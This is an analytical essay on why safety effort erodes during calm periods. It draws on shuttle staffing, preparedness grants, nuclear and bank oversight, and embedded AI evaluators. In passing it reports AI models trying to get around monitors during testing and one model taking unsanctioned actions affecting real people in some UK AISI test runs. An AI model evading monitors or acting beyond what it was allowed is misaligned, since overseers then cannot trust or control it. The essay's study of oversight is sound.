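| NASA employees working on the shuttle | 3,781 | 2,195 | 1,718 |
| Contractors' employees | 26,310 | 17,281 | 15,744 |
| Total | 30,091 | 19,476 | 17,462 |
| Shuttle flights that fiscal year | 7 | 8 | 4 |

The workforce shrank by 42% from 1993 to 2002, and flights fell by about as much. But NASA probably wasn't just matching its staff to its workload, because by 1997 the workforce was already 35% smaller and the shuttle was flying more often than in 1993.

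The shuttle's budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power over the decade, while NASA's whole budget lost 13%. Inspections fell faster than staff. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that Kennedy Space Center had reduced its mandatory government inspections by more than 80%. Marshall Space Flight Center cut its government inspection points from 49,000 in 1990 to 13,700 in 2002. But the board described the weaknesses in maintenance and quality checks as unrelated to the loss of Columbia.

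The lack of a recent accident was only one reason for the cuts. The Cold War had ended, Washington wanted to balance the federal budget, and the White House made NASA cover cost overruns on the International Space Station from the same budget as the shuttle. These pressures would have existed even if Challenger had been more recent.

The years without an accident made the cuts easier to defend. In 1995 an advisory committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the early space program, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended much less NASA oversight, including a smaller safety organization. NASA's safety panel replied that this assumption "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". NASA followed Kraft's advice and handed most shuttle operations to a single contractor.

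NASA's safety staff were in a weak position to object. A 1990 government audit found that the safety offices at the agency's field centers got most of their money from the programs they were supposed to check, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this was still true in 2003. Safety teams at AI companies are in much the same position, because the company that wants to release a model also pays the people who test it.

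NASA realized before the second shuttle accident that it had cut staff too far. After several close calls, an independent team warned in 1999 that managers were using past success to justify taking more risk. By early 2000 NASA's leaders had decided to stop downsizing and hire several hundred people. The total shuttle workforce rose slightly in 2001, but by 2002 it was lower than when the hiring began. Near misses can apparently stop a decline, though they didn't reverse this one.

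### Normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA kept flying with a fault it knew about, which staff numbers don't explain. She introduced the term "normalization of deviance" for the way people come to accept a known fault because nothing terrible has happened yet. The Columbia board took up the idea and found the same history in Challenger's O-rings and Columbia's foam.

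The process went roughly like this:

1. The shuttle's design did not allow for the fault. Hot gas was not supposed to reach the O-rings, and foam was not supposed to hit the shuttle.
2. The fault occurred anyway, and the crew came home safely. Engineers studied the damage and concluded that the shuttle could tolerate it.
3. That decision set a precedent. When the same damage appeared again, it matched what the engineers now expected, so they no longer treated it as a warning.
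4. Somewhat worse damage appeared, the crew again came home safely, and the range of acceptable damage grew.

Foam had come off one part of the shuttle's fuel tank on about 10% of the flights for which NASA had pictures. When a large piece came off in October 2002, three months before Columbia's final launch, managers classified the problem as less serious than earlier cases.

In Vaughan's account, normalization of deviance can happen without anyone knowingly breaking a rule or forgetting the danger. The engineers examined these faults repeatedly. A company could therefore drift in the same way even with a fully staffed safety team, so this is a separate problem from budget cuts.

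The engineers' mistake was partly statistical. Suppose each foam strike had a 2% chance of destroying the shuttle. The shuttle would still have about an 82% chance of surviving ten strikes in a row (0.98^10). Ten safe landings would be almost as likely with this dangerous fault as with a harmless one, so they would be weak evidence of safety, even though they would feel like strong evidence.

Accepting a known fault can be reasonable. NASA kept a list of critical shuttle components, with a reason for accepting the risk from each, and it could never have flown the shuttle if it had insisted on eliminating every such risk. The Columbia board objected more specifically that the engineers understood what was happening to the O-rings and foam but never why. Without knowing the cause, they couldn't say how bad the next case might be.

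AI developers now have many faults of this kind to classify, since most of the misbehavior they were investigating in 2026 is not known to have harmed anyone. If a model tries to get around its monitor during testing and the company releases it without incident, the same behavior in the next model will look familiar. The company might be right to worry less if it has found and fixed the cause, but it has much less reason to if it has merely seen the behavior fifty times.

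### Preparedness grants after 2001

In the weeks after September 11, 2001, someone mailed anthrax to journalists and politicians, and five people died. According to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, the president signed a $2.9 billion bioterrorism spending bill in January 2002, including $1.1 billion to improve preparedness, disease surveillance and hospital capacity.

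Much of the money since then has gone through two grant programs. The Public Health Emergency Preparedness program (PHEP) pays state and local health departments to plan for emergencies, track outbreaks and run laboratories. The Hospital Preparedness Program (HPP) helps hospitals prepare for a sudden rush of patients. The table shows approximate regular appropriations, with the last column adjusted for consumer price inflation.

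| Fiscal year | PHEP | HPP | Both, in 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $920 million | $515 million | $2,450 million |
| 2007 | $765 million | $475 million | $1,930 million |
| 2010 | $760 million | $425 million | $1,750 million |
| 2014 | $655 million | $255 million | $1,240 million |
| 2017 | $660 million | $255 million | $1,200 million |
| 2020 | $675 million | $275 million | $1,180 million |
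| 2023 | $735 million | $305 million | $1,100 million |
| 2025 | $735 million | $305 million | $1,040 million |

The budget lines have changed over the years and sometimes include smaller related programs, so small differences between rows mean little. The overall direction is clear. In real terms the two programs together lost 57% of their funding in 21 years. The average annual change is

(1,040 / 2,450)^(1/21) − 1 ≈ −4.0%

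Most of the loss came early, with funding falling by an average of 6.6% a year until 2014 and 1.6% a year after that. Hospitals lost more than health departments, partly because Congress cut the Hospital Preparedness Program (HPP) by more than a quarter in 2014 alone. *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States* (Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli, 2020) also found that HPP's budget shrank from 2003 to 2018. Congress kept Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) funding at $735 million for fiscal 2026, according to Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026), so inflation reduced its real value again.

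The H1N1 flu pandemic began in 2009, Ebola reached the United States in 2014, and COVID-19 arrived in 2020, so these were not quiet years for public health. Congress provided a lot of emergency money after each outbreak, but mostly outside the regular grants. It did not restore those grants even after COVID-19. Funding for the two programs rose by about 9% from 2020 to 2023, while prices rose by about 18%.

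The emergency money rose and fell much more sharply. According to Trust for America's Health (2024), a nonprofit that argues for more public health funding, a program that reads the genes of viruses and bacteria to track outbreaks received over $1.7 billion in 2021. When that money ended in 2024, the program would have only its regular $40 million a year. The government had also invested more than $500 million in testing wastewater for diseases, and the next budget proposed $20 million.

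Scott Harris, Alabama's state health officer, described the same cycle for tuberculosis in an interview with Trust for America's Health (2025). An outbreak brings attention and money, and the health department controls the outbreak. People soon say, "There isn't any tuberculosis; why are we sending money to that program?" The next outbreak starts the cycle again.

Fading attention is only one possible explanation for the decline in the regular grants. Some of the early money paid for laboratories and equipment that states didn't have to buy twice. In 2011 Congress also capped the part of federal spending that it sets each year, and programs unrelated to disease lost money too. A fall of perhaps a fifth could easily be sensible after a rush to build something new, but the grants fell by more than half during years that included the worst pandemic in a century, which is harder to explain that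 way.

### Programs that survive with less

Both grant programs still exist, which fits the view that institutions outlast attention. In 2025 the president proposed abolishing HPP and cutting PHEP by 52%, a figure reported by ASPPH, the association of American schools of public health. Congress refused both and slightly increased the budget line that contains HPP, to $307 million for fiscal 2026 according to Trust for America's Health's *Hospital Preparedness Program / Health Care Readiness and Recovery (HCRR)* (2026). HPP pays recipients in all 50 states, and Healthbeat's *White House calls this 9/11-era fund ‘wasteful.’* (2025) found that both Texas and California relied on it.

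The programs had enough supporters to defeat abolition, a visible threat with a set date. Those supporters were much worse at protecting the budgets from inflation. A senator can vote to save a program and tell hospitals back home that the vote was a victory, even if the budget stays flat for a fifth year and buys less each time.

Smaller programs can disappear. In 1996, after the bombings in New York and Oklahoma City and a nerve gas attack in Tokyo, the US government started a program to help cities prepare for weapons of mass destruction. It brought police, firefighters, ambulance crews and hospitals together in 127 places. *Healthcare Preparedness* notes that the program has had no funding since 2011, although some of its local committees carried on.

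An agency can also lose staff while its budget stays the same. Congress gave the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which runs PHEP, about $9.1 billion for fiscal 2026, almost the same as the year before. By May 2026 the CDC had about 3,600 fewer employees than in the fall of 2024, a drop of roughly 28%, according to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026). During 2025 the White House budget office also released the agency's money in 30-day portions. That June the CDC told Wisconsin to expect only part of its PHEP award for now, according to the Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *PHEP Grant Award Update*.

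The administration caused the CDC's losses deliberately, so forgetfulness had little to do with them. The losses are still a warning against judging AI oversight by its budget, because a future administration could remove an AI testing body's staff without cutting its funding.

### How much governments spend on testing AI

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had an appropriation of $15 million in June 2026. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released that month, would have authorized $100 million a year. That is a little under seven times as much, though Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office called it an order of magnitude more.

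An authorization only permits Congress to spend money. The appropriations committees decide each year how much CAISI gets, and they often provide less than the authorized amount. If the draft had become law and the committees had provided only $30 million, CAISI would have had new legal duties, including licensing auditors, but less than a third of the money the draft's sponsors thought it needed.

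They had good reason to want more. If one technical employee costs $300,000 a year with overheads, $15 million pays for 50 people and leaves nothing for computing. The draft would also have let CAISI pay critical experts more than the normal federal scale allows. Higher pay might matter as much as the budget, because people who can evaluate a frontier model can usually earn several times as much by helping to build one.

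Britain spends far more. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million (nearly $90 million) a year and more than 100 technical staff. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, had more than 125 staff that year, but not all of them worked on safety. The office also funds research and promotes the use of AI, and only one of its units specializes in AI safety.

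None of these budgets has shrunk so far. Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024 for the institute that became CAISI, and the center's funding has since grown by about half from that very low base. This is weak evidence against the view that safety effort fades with public attention, since two of these bodies kept their funding even though governments removed the word "safety" from their names.

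It's too early to be reassured. NASA didn't start cutting the shuttle's budget until five years after Challenger, and the two preparedness grants were still close to their peak in 2004. If AI testing bodies follow the shuttle's timetable, the first serious cuts would come around 2028, five years after the alarm of 2023. A budget that shrinks by 4% a year, as the preparedness grants did, loses about 18% of its value in five years, or 29% at the grants' faster rate of decline up to 2014.

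The work is also growing. If CAISI had to test twice as many models on the same budget, it would have half as much money for each, even without inflation.

### OpenAI's safety teams since 2023

OpenAI has closed three teams whose work was to prepare for much more capable AI.

| Team | Its job | Opened | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Find ways to control AI smarter than people | July 2023 | May 2024 |
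| AGI Readiness | Advise on whether the company and the world were ready for human-level AI | Before 2024 | October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Explain the company's mission and help staff keep to it | September 2024 | February 2026 |

OpenAI started its Superalignment team with a promise to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. Ten months later the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within hours of each other, and the company moved the remaining researchers to other teams. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never provided the promised share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

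OpenAI's AGI Readiness team closed when its leader, Miles Brundage, left to work on AI policy outside the company. Mission Alignment had only six or seven people, and OpenAI transferred them to other teams. It called this routine reorganization and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist". The same month, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit.

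OpenAI said in its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey, published in July 2026, that several of its teams work mainly on technical safety research, under Johannes Heidecke and Mia Glaese. Their subjects include dangerous capabilities, scheming, oversight of models, and interpretability, the attempt to work out what is happening inside a model. One group works on automating alignment research, which was the Superalignment team's central plan.

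The technical work has therefore continued without the team that started it, much as the government often keeps a commitment after closing the agency responsible for it. Nothing on the list obviously replaces AGI Readiness or Mission Alignment. That could be because the survey asked only about technical research, but it could also mean nobody now has the job of telling OpenAI's leaders that the company isn't ready.

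These closures fit poorly with the idea that safety efforts decline gradually in quiet periods. Superalignment lasted less than a year, at a time when public interest in AI risk was intense. Competition better explains Leike's complaint about products, and a leadership dispute at the company in late 2023 probably mattered too. Sutskever had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, and Altman returned within days. A small team that depends on one or two senior people can close whenever they leave.

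### Why a growing team can have a falling share

OpenAI's list of teams doesn't include the number of people who work on safety. In its survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies for the approximate number of full-time technical staff on each safety team. Of the five companies that returned the survey, only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety. Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, named their teams but didn't give their sizes. The institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

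Even a headcount would be ambiguous. Suppose a company has 50 safety researchers among 1,000 employees, and three years later it has 150 among 6,000. The company can truthfully say it has tripled its safety team, even though safety's share of the staff has halved from 5% to 2.5%.

OpenAI's promise of computing power was ambiguous in the same way, because it covered a share of what the company had secured *to date*. If a company's computing power triples every year, 20% of its 2023 total is less than 7% of its total a year later and about 0.25% after four years. OpenAI could have kept its promise in full while safety research became a tiny part of what it did.

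Safety staff can be measured by number or by share of the company's employees, and the better measure depends on the work. Finding a method that reliably detects deception in a model might take 50 good researchers, whether the company has 1,000 employees or 10,000, so the number matters more for that kind of research. Testing and monitoring grow with the number of models and users, so the share matters more there. Bank supervision at the Federal Reserve also outgrew its staff, because the number of supervisors barely fell but the banks they watched grew much larger.

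Headcounts may also become a less useful measure of safety work as AI does more of the research. A team of 20 people directing thousands of agents could run more tests than 200 people could in 2023, if the company gives it enough computing power. By 2030, outsiders will probably learn more from the share of computing power spent on safety than from the number of safety staff.

Some safety money is now held outside the companies' own teams. In its survey answers, OpenAI pointed to its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, which in March 2026 promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year. One of the main areas is AI resilience, which includes independent testing and safety standards, though the foundation is also paying for medical research. Even a small part of $1 billion would exceed CAISI's whole budget. But much of the foundation's wealth comes from its stake in OpenAI, so it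 might have less to give in a year when the company does badly.

If the leading developers keep growing as fast as they have, their safety teams will probably be larger after several quiet years than they are now, but safety will probably have a smaller share of their staff and computing power. A company could then truthfully describe its safety effort as the biggest in its history, even though each safety researcher would have more models, users and incidents to deal with than in 2026.

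## Which arrangements have kept safety effort going

Some safety programs have lasted through long calm periods because they didn't depend on anyone staying alarmed. They charge the industry for its own oversight, for example, or collect evidence of danger in years when nothing goes wrong. By contrast, the offices that checked the space shuttle got their money from the shuttle program, and hospital preparedness grants lost value whenever Congress left the amount unchanged. None of the lasting programs prevents every kind of erosion, and most of the AI versions so far are weaker than the originals.

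### Fees instead of appropriations

A regulator's budget is harder to cut when it comes from fees on the industry being regulated. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, charges each operating power reactor about $5 million a year. Since 1990, Congress has required it to recover all or most of its budget through fees. Congress still sets the budget, but cutting it saves taxpayers very little, so anyone looking for savings has little reason to cut it.

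The companies that pay the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) fees want savings. The NRC had about 4,000 staff in 2010 and fewer than 3,000 a decade later, after expected reactor orders failed to arrive and utilities complained about the cost. In 2019 Congress limited the annual fee for reactors. Some of the cuts were sensible, because there was less work to do.

Bank regulators have more control over their funding. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, sets its own fees and spends the money without needing Congress to appropriate it. Unlike the drug-review fees, these have no expiry date. But a regulator can become afraid of losing a bank that pays a large share of its fees. Before the 2008 crisis, Washington Mutual provided 12% to 15% of the Office of Thrift Supervision's revenue and could have switched to another regulator. Senate investigators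 later found that the office had been far too lenient. Washington Mutual became the largest bank failure in US history, and Congress abolished the office.

Opponents can also attack the funding itself. Dodd-Frank let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw money from the Federal Reserve, up to 12% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. Lenders argued that this was unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court disagreed, 7 to 2, in 2024. But in February 2025 the bureau's acting director turned down the next quarter's money, telling the Fed that the bureau didn't need it. That July Congress lowered the cap to 6.5% in a budget bill that passed the Senate on the vice president's tie-breaking vote.

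No major AI testing body relies on fees for its funding. New York comes closest, because the RAISE Act puts its oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which already charges banks and insurers for supervising them. AI developers could easily afford such fees. If ten of them split the $100 million a year that the Great American AI Act would have authorized for CAISI, each would pay $10 million a year, or 2% of revenue for the smallest developer that SB 53 counts as large.

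### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 hurt utilities that had nothing to do with it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licenses for about a year and ordered expensive changes at every plant. Executives concluded that another accident anywhere could destroy the industry, and by December they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

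Roughly every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends about two weeks at each plant, watching people work. The team judges the plant against standards stricter than the NRC's legal minimum and grades it from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO tells the industry's chief executives the grades at a private annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the others. The reports are confidential, which encourages staff to be candid but keeps the public from checking the findings.

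A poor INPO grade also raises a plant's insurance premiums, even in a year without accidents. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own together, requires INPO membership and takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sets standards for US nuclear plants, which makes it hard for one company to weaken its own. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in 1990. INPO wasn't solely responsible for the drop, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also tightened its rules.

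Peer pressure was not enough without the regulator. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then bluntly blamed the company's top management, and the company's two most senior executives left early the next year.

Even together, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can miss a serious problem. In 2002, 23 years after the Three Mile Island accident, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. Neither organization had caught it.

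The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has lasted partly because its members were mostly local monopolies when they founded it. A utility in Ohio would lose no customers by teaching one in Georgia how to run a reactor. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an incident at one could bring new rules for all of them or send business to its rivals. Their nearest equivalent to INPO, the Frontier Model Forum, shares information among its members but doesn't inspect or grade them. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Elon Musk suggested something closer to INPO in September 2026, in which the leading American developers and several Chinese ones would test each other's models before release.

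### Near-miss reports

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they were allowed to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and barely cleared the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots afterward, but no one had warned TWA's pilots.

The FAA started a reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA took over as a neutral party. Anyone in aviation can report a problem to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Analysts read each report, sometimes call the person who sent it for details, and then remove the names. Someone who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system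 receives around 100,000 reports a year.

Reports like these give safety staff new evidence even when there has been no crash, which works against the complacency that lets enforcement lapse. But volunteers choose what to send, so the number of reports can't show how common a problem is, and nobody has to act on them. Warnings in the FAA's own data can also go unheeded. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport outside Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that the FAA's records from before the crash showed 85 very close encounters between helicopters and airliners there in a little over three years.

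AI developers could do better than aviation in one respect, because they can keep a transcript of nearly everything a model does and search it later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a search. Staff first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests and found the three break-ins the company disclosed in July. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, they found a fourth incident, from January, in a batch the scan had missed. Anthropic might never have found it if METR hadn't asked for the records. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

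Government testers have also produced near-miss data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs (21%) of an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The test had live internet access and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. It is still much more informative than a count of disasters, because five years without one rule out only rates above about 0.6 a year.

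SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state government that can also fine them, and it offers nothing like the FAA's leniency toward those who report. A developer that isn't sure whether an event counts therefore has some reason to decide that it doesn't.

### Resident examiners and scheduled tests

The Comptroller's office stations examiners full-time at the largest national banks, where they read internal reports and question managers. These examiners can look for problems without waiting for a complaint or a failure, so the regulator is less likely to stop enforcing its rules when nothing has gone wrong. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every nuclear plant and moves them after at most seven years so that they don't become too attached to the people they inspect.

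Having regulators on site isn't enough to prevent serious failures. In 2012 the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase while the bank's traders in London were losing $6.2 billion on derivatives. Senate investigators found that the bank had left important information out of its reports to those examiners. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners saw serious problems but hesitated to act.

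Bank stress tests help keep people asking what a disaster would do. In the first big round, in 2009, US regulators simulated a deeper recession and told 10 of the 19 largest banking companies to raise a total of $75 billion. The Fed has run tests every year since 2011, and a bank that does badly must hold more capital even if the economy is fine. The annual schedule has held up better than the tests' strictness. In 2019 the Fed stopped failing most banks for poor planning, and in 2025 it proposed publishing its models and averaging results over two years. Banks can fairly object to secret models, but a bank that knows the models can arrange its business to pass.

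The nearest AI equivalent is a pilot that METR ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models so it could assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. All four joined voluntarily, and no regulator was waiting to act on a bad result. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its dependence on good relations with the companies had influenced its process and how hard it resisted redactions.

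### METR's staff at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to Anthropic, citing bank supervision as a precedent. On October 15 the company announced that it had begun by giving six METR employees company equipment, workspace, and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories of sensitive information set in advance, and it decides what belongs in them.

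The comparison with banks is limited because a bank can't dismiss the Comptroller's examiners, while Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges (2026) makes this point about METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and also thinks it has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

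METR's funding has helped keep safety effort going because Anthropic couldn't put METR out of business, although it could end METR's access. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment of how much AI is speeding up the company's research, though it used free access to Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). By August, METR had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, nearly five times CAISI's yearly appropriation.

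### What outside reviewers found without a disaster

METR's October review shows what an outsider can find in a year when models broke into real systems but caused no disaster. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as their best guess, but they attributed the low risk more to the models' limited abilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

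If good safeguards explain a quiet period, it may continue as models improve, but if the models can't do much harm yet, it will end when they can. A count of disasters would be zero in both cases, so it can't show which explanation is right.

METR's review was modest. It took place before the October access began and relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

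More access let METR learn more, but it could publish less of what it learned. From August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed Anthropic employees and studied internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If the models are safe because their abilities are limited, faster progress will end that protection sooner.

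Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster, which is a legitimate reason and arguably a safety one. METR was still able to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

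Readers then have to trust METR's judgment. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify, so evaluators should focus on producing evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Outsiders could then rely less on trust and tell a good evaluator from an overly friendly one.

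### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI announced its own version on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups. All four may publish findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| Assessor | Subject | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six staff for four months; needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what employees say |
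| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, unpaid; can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

The ban on publishing about internal-only models is the most worrying of these terms. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) notes that one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident was unreleased. Transluce couldn't publish its test results for a model like that. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version. Transluce can also ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will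 publicly report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

Sam Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of that promise, and Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Apollo has the right to explain publicly how redactions limit its conclusions, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unflattering. These are good terms for a pilot, but both pilots with a stated length should be over by spring 2027. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment next year but haven't settled the details. OpenAI could end outside scrutiny just by not signing the next agreement.

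Even permanent evaluators would need someone to act on their findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find flaws but can't change a company's behavior by themselves. She wants companies to have a duty to fix what the testers find. The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would require embedded evaluators.

### Liability and insurance

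Liability partly makes up for a lack of enforcement, because victims can sue even when regulators do nothing. Companies that insure against these lawsuits pay for the risk every year. The best historical case is probably the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, the year after a boiler explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than a thousand people. It spent much of its premium income inspecting the boilers it insured. Even if a factory owner had forgotten the *Sultana* after ten years, the insurer still had a reason to inspect the owner's boilers, because it would have to pay if one exploded.

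Insurers can relax in calm years too. After a wave of ransomware attacks, American insurers raised the price of cyber insurance steeply in 2021 and demanded better security from their customers. By 2023 prices were falling again as insurers competed for business.

Nuclear power has a more unusual scheme, in which each site carries about $500 million of ordinary liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operator of every reactor in the country must contribute, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. A poorly run plant in another state is therefore a financial risk to every utility. The law also caps the industry's total liability at the size of this pool, so the public bears the risk of any costs above it.

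A similar pool could change how AI developers respond to careless rivals. Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's current frameworks, a careless rival can be a reason to loosen a commitment. If six developers each owed up to $500 million for a major incident at any one of them, the pool would total up to $3 billion, and each company would have a strong reason to ask what the other five were doing and to demand an inspection of any that seemed careless.

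Insurers have so far moved toward excluding AI risks. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2025 and is considering more for AI agents, Faegre Drinker reports. An insurer that has excluded a risk has no reason to inspect it. The exclusions may be a sensible response to a risk nobody can price yet, and insurers could cover it again as claims accumulate. But a quiet period wouldn't produce the large claims they need to set a price.

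### The proposed standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an organization that would test frontier models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities before release. The industry would pay for it and the United States would lead it. Testing could be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model there. Days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. By September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body.

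The model for both plans is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, member-funded organization that writes rules for American brokerage firms, examines them and fines them. FINRA is durable because federal law requires nearly every firm that deals with the public to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Still, FINRA's own review in 2009 found that its examiners had missed chances to catch the enormous frauds run by Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford.

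An AI version would not depend on yearly appropriations, and it would give every developer the same test, so a cautious company wouldn't fall behind by taking it. Both are advantages over pledges and pilots. But while membership is voluntary, it would depend on money from the companies it tests, as Washington Mutual's regulator did, and the problem would be worse. If five developers split the cost equally, each would supply 20% of the budget and could leave whenever it liked.

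### Which arrangements one party can undo

| Arrangement | What keeps it going | Who could stop or weaken it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fee-funded regulator | Statute | The agency's head, by not spending the money |
| INPO | Shared risk, an insurer and the NRC | Probably nobody |
| NASA's near-miss reports | Trust and the FAA's leniency | The FAA, which pays for it |
| Resident bank examiners | Statute | The regulator's leaders |
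| METR at Anthropic | Goodwill | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's assessors | Short agreements | OpenAI |
| Liability | Courts and statutes | A legislature, by granting immunity |
| Standards body | Goodwill at first, perhaps a statute later | Any large member, while it is voluntary |

No law created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but utilities had reasons beyond goodwill to stay in it. A utility that left would have lost its insurance and faced suspicion from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI company that stops inviting evaluators would get some bad publicity, though perhaps not much after several calm years.

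Small chances of quitting also add up. Suppose six developers all have embedded evaluators, and each has a 10% chance a year of ending the arrangement. After five years, three or four would probably still have them (6 × 0.9^5 ≈ 3.5), but there is only a 4% chance that all six would. The real figure could be lower, because each departure makes the next one easier to justify.

A statute would remove that risk, and some developers are asking for one. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for developers to engage independent evaluators regularly, and for governments and industry to make sure the evaluators have money and access. Anthropic has set a target of December 15 for a more detailed proposal. Industry requests need careful reading, however. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's plan for federal rules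 described the preemption of state laws far more fully than the assessors and measurement methods that the rest of the plan depended on. If Congress passed preemption first, developers would have what they wanted before the evaluators existed.

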